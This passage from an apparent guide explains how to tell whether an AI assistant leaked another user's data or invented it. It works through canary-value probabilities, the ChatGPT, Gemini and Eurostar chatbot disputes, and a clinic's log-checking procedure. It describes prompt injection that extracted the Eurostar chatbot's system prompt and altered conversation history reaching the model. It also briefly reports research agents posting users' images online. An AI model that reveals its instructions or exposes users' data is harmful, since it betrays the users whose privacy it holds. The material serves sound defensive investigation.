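| The same details in several answers | All four |
| A match with a real person in public sources | Memorisation, a web search, the patient's own context or a leak, and coincidence if the name is common |
| A match with several private details in a database record | A leak or the patient's own context, and memorisation if the details were once public |
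| Another account's planted value | A leak, unless the value reached the tester some other way |
| The planted value and a log entry showing that the tester's request read it | A leak, by the route in the log |

Even a planted value shorter than the clinic's is much stronger than anything above it. Suppose it has 12 characters, each chosen at random from the 26 lower-case letters and ten digits. There are

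36¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸

possible values, so a single guess is right with probability 1/36¹², or about 2 in 10¹⁹. Even if the team planted 100 such values and the assistant wrote a million random-looking strings, the probability of any match would be at most

100 × 1,000,000 / 36¹² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 1 in 50 billion.

The names and patterns a model tends to produce don't affect this calculation, because a random value is equally unlikely to match any guess. But the value has to come from a proper random number generator, because if the tester asks a model for a random code, another copy of that model might make up the same one.

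The calculation rules out only a lucky guess. The assistant may still have repeated the planted value because the tester accidentally pasted it into the chat or the test program put it in the prompt. The tester can use the log to rule out these possibilities and see which component returned the record.

### The ChatGPT report on Bugcrowd

In three public disputes, the reporter had no planted value and couldn't see the operator's logs. In the first, *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes ChatGPT giving Uzonyi medical information that had not come from Uzonyi's own account or files. Uzonyi was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes, not attacking it, although the report's title calls the problem a prompt injection.

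Uzonyi reported it through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. Bugcrowd's records show a second report, which reviewers marked as a duplicate, and a third, more urgent one. OpenAI later reopened the case, saying that a wider internal review had validated a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The company fixed the issue, rated the report P1, the highest priority, and paid $2,000.

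| Question | Uzonyi | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT produce unexpected output? | Yes | Yes, output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation |
| Was there a technical fault? | Yes | Yes, now fixed |
| Did the data belong to another user? | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Did it include real medical information? | Yes | Not confirmed |

Uzonyi's account is inconsistent on the third question. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user, but later writes that OpenAI did not confirm this. The later passage is consistent with OpenAI's statement. Uzonyi also says that OpenAI based its decision on a check of internal logs, but then describes that check as an inference.

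The payment shows that OpenAI considered the fault serious. It had refused to treat the transcription problem as a vulnerability, so it presumably found something worse here than a model making up text from a blank prompt. But a company can pay for a fault that could have exposed a record without confirming that this record was real.

Uzonyi proposes two possible causes: a cache that mixed up two users' requests, or a document search that wasn't restricted to one user's files. Either could explain what Uzonyi saw, but no test distinguished between them, and OpenAI hasn't published the cause.

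Uzonyi also recommends that companies check their internal records before closing such a report, especially if it contains specific and consistent personal details. The transcription case shows that such details can be invented, so they are poor evidence of a leak. They still justify searching the logs, because an unnecessary search would harm the company far less than missing a real exposure.

### The Gemini notebook

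hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes a case that remained unresolved. The company's researchers were testing Google's Gemini API in February 2026 or earlier. When they deliberately triggered an error, the API returned a long text that looked like another user's prompt. It contained a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines program code with its results, in which somebody had trained a program to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

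Three observations suggested a leak. The researchers had sent nothing about programming or machine learning, so the notebook wasn't an obvious continuation of their input. The way they triggered the error could plausibly make a server return the wrong part of its memory. They also searched the web for distinctive parts of the text and found no exact matches, which made memorisation less likely.

The notebook itself pointed towards invention. It imported a tool from `sklearn.naive_identity_matrix`, a module that doesn't exist. One step split each review into a list of words, and the next used a command that works only on text, yet the notebook showed successful results. It also displayed the dimensions of a table with 40,000 rows and 146,144 columns. At eight bytes per number, that table needs

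40,000 × 146,144 × 8 ≈ 46.8 billion bytes

of memory. Most computers would have failed while creating it, but the notebook reported a memory error only later.

hCaptcha points out that real notebooks can contain such contradictions. People run the cells out of order, edit the code after running it and paste in results from elsewhere. The nonexistent module is harder to explain as a slip of the keyboard. Even so, a user of a coding assistant might have pasted in a notebook that a model wrote earlier. Signs of machine writing would then show that some model wrote the text, but not that Gemini invented it in response to hCaptcha's request.

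The plausible parts are no more conclusive. The notebook's counts of 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative reviews match those of a well-known public dataset, so a model could have learned them from many tutorials.

Google could not reproduce the problem and eventually concluded that the model might have hallucinated the text, which hCaptcha considers possible. On the published evidence, the model seems somewhat more likely to have invented the text than leaked it, because the notebook has several errors that would have stopped it from running. The web search is weaker evidence, because much of a model's training data may no longer be online, and a model can combine several memorised texts into one that appears nowhere.

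Searching Google's records could have provided much better evidence. hCaptcha notes that an operator probably stores users' prompts or hashes of them (short fingerprints calculated from the text), and could check whether anyone had sent this long, unusual notebook. hCaptcha doesn't report whether Google checked.

### The Eurostar chatbot

The dispute over Eurostar's chatbot was about missing checks, and nobody claimed to have seen another customer's data. In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published four findings about the train operator's public chatbot. Willing (2025) quotes the firm's researcher, Ross Donald, at length in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Michael D'Angelo, who works on the testing tool Promptfoo, replied that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities because Donald had not shown that anyone could cross a security boundary.

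| Finding | What Donald showed | D'Angelo's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The server checked only the latest message | Altered earlier messages reached the model | This matters only if the check protects data or actions, and none were shown |
| Prompt injection revealed internal details | The chatbot disclosed its system prompt and the model's name | Some AI companies publish their system prompts |
| The chat window displayed unfiltered HTML | The tester could make HTML appear in his own chat | This is a real flaw, but of low severity unless it affects somebody else |
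| The server didn't verify conversation and message identifiers | It accepted made-up identifiers | This could expose other chats, but nobody showed that it did |

Donald and D'Angelo largely agree on the facts. Donald wrote that the prompt injection "did not expose other users' data", and he warned mainly about what could happen if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to customers' accounts. D'Angelo thinks the recommended fixes are sound. They disagree about whether a missing check should be called a vulnerability before anyone has shown harm.

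D'Angelo is right that the findings don't demonstrate a leak, but they don't demonstrate that other customers' chats were safe either. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes Pen Test Partners as saying that it didn't try to read other users' conversations. Accepting "hello" as an identifier shows that the server didn't enforce the right format, but doesn't show that it would return a stranger's chat to someone who supplied that chat's identifier. Quarkslab did show this for the medical assistant it tested.

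Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. That is a good answer to concerns about bookings and accounts, but a less complete one to the fourth finding. Customers may type names or booking references into a public chat, and a login on the booking system wouldn't protect those messages. Eurostar could have settled whether information leaked between chats by opening one in each of two browsers, planting a value in the first, and checking whether it appeared in the second. This wouldn't have required opening a real customer's conversation.

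Pen Test Partners emailed its report to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and a reminder on 18 June, but got no reply. On 7 July, it contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar told the firm to use the reporting programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and could find no record of the report.

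Pen Test Partners says a Eurostar security executive suggested the firm's persistence might look like blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first email. Donald denied making any threat, and the published accounts don't describe one.

It isn't entirely clear what Eurostar fixed. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publication, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. Eurostar told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues from early testing, which is hard to reconcile with a first report that went unanswered for weeks.

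### What the clinic should do with a report

The clinic can do what none of these outside researchers could, which is to trace the answer back through its own systems. For the report about Martin Oakes, the procedure could be:

1. Acknowledge the report and make one person responsible for it. Ask for the time, the account, the full conversation and any request number. Ask the patient to keep the answer private and not to try to get more.
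2. Stop the automatic deletion of logs and cached answers from that period.
3. Find the request and recover everything the model received, including earlier messages, uploaded files, saved notes and the results of tool calls.
4. Search the clinic's records, as they stood at that time, for the most distinctive details in the answer.
5. Check whether a tool, a cache or a document search returned another patient's data to this request, and whether the application delivered another session's answer to this patient.
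6. If the logs show an exposure or can't rule one out, switch off the affected feature, look for other affected patients and start the clinic's privacy-incident process.
7. Tell the patient who reported it what the clinic found and what it couldn't determine.

Trying to reproduce the answer can help the clinic find the fault, but it can't replace steps 3 to 5. If a reviewer types the same question ten times and sees nothing unusual, those ten new requests don't show what happened in the original one, which is still in the log.

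In step 4, the appointment at 11:20 on 7 January is more useful than the name, because a large clinic may well have a patient called Martin Oakes by coincidence. The result can also depend on the date of the search. An early version of Churilov's study checked package names against lists older than the experiment, so it counted some packages registered in between as invented. Using a later list can cause the opposite error, since about 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. At the clinic, Martin Oakes might have left since the answer appeared, or another man of that name might have registered.

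Logs that hold patients' details are themselves a risk. The clinic can reduce it by storing the record identifiers that each tool returned, together with a keyed hash of distinctive values such as phone numbers:

```python
def fingerprint(value):
    clean = value.strip().lower()
    return hmac.new(LOG_KEY, clean.encode(), "sha256").hexdigest()
```

To check a reported phone number, the clinic calculates its keyed hash and searches the log for a match. A hash without a key would offer little protection, because a thief could hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and compare the results with the log. The clinic should store the key separately from the logs and write phone numbers in one standard format before hashing them. A hash of a whole prompt is less useful, since it won't match if only part of the prompt leaked.

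If the clinic's logs show that no tool returned Martin Oakes's record and the prompt didn't mention him, and he isn't a patient, the model probably invented his record or memorised it. But the company that runs the model could also have leaked another customer's data. On 5 June 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude API reported answers that seemed to belong to other customers' prompts. In *AI API security* (2026), cside, which sells browser-security software, calls the reports consistent with a leak but unconfirmed. It says Anthropic's status page listed elevated errors on several models but no exposure of data. To check for such a leak, the clinic should send its provider the request number and ask the provider to search its own logs.

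Even an operator that knows data was exposed can't always identify the people affected. OpenAI could estimate that a fault in March 2023 might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window, as IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023) reports. In September 2026, it disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 images from users on outside websites, but it couldn't trace them to individual users, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026).

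The clinic's reply should reflect how much it was able to check. It can justifiably say "the model made it up" if the logs are complete, no such patient existed, and no other patient's data reached the request. If the clinic had already deleted the logs, it should say that it found no evidence of an exposure but can't rule one out.
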